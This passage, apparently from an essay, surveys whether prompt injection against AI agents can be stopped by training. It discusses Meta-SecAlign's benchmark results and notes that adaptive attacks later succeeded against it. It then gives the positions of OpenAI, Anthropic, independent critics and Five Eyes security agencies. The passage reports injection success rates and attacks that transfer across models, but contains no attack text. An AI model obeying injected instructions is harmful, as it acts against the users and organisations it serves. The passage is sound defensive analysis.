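Model-level defenses avoid the problem because they don't restrict the plan. Meta-SecAlign, the trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's user tasks when there were no attacks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that training might be the more practical approach. However, the original Llama completed only 10.0% of the tasks, which is suspicious because training against injection shouldn't make a model more than five times as good at ordinary tasks. The way the original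 model formats its tool calls might explain the gap. The attacks also weren't adapted to the defense, and adaptive attacks have since succeeded against Meta-SecAlign models most of the time.

### Whether training can be enough

The organizations that build, test and regulate agents mostly agree that training won't be enough by itself, although some are more hopeful than others.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Three months later, it said that it expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human could, but that relying on this would not always be feasible or cost-effective. It therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. The announcement of GPT-Red expresses more optimism about training, but still describes automated red-teaming as one measure alongside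 layered safeguards and monitoring.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. It says it wants agents to be able to do high-value tasks without significant risk from injection. TechFeed reports that after the release of Opus 5, Anthropic was still advising customers to give agents only the permissions they need, isolate unverified content and have people confirm important actions.

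The Arena's organizers, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for architectural defenses in addition to training, mainly because nearly identical attacks worked in many scenarios and against several families of models. They think this suggests a general weakness in how language models follow instructions, which the next round of training might not remove.

Independent commentators are more skeptical of training. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, looked at a benchmark on which a single attack on that model succeeded about one time in 20, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. He doesn't think training is the way forward, and wants developers to assume that a motivated attacker will succeed. Security expert Bruce Schneier was more impressed by Opus 5, but he still holds that preventing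 injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter on his post replied that the paper he linked concerns jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might be able to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, because the argument for impossibility depends on how today's models work, and nobody cited here has proved that every possible model must have the same weakness.

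National security agencies are the most cautious. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to rely on safeguards that don't involve a model. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. CAISI stresses that security tests have to keep changing and that buyers should compare models because their resistance to attack differs sharply. It doesn't take a position on whether training can be enough.

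In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models they run on, including prompt injection. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, a company should not yet use an agent to pay its bills from files that strangers can edit, even if the agent's model does well on a benchmark.
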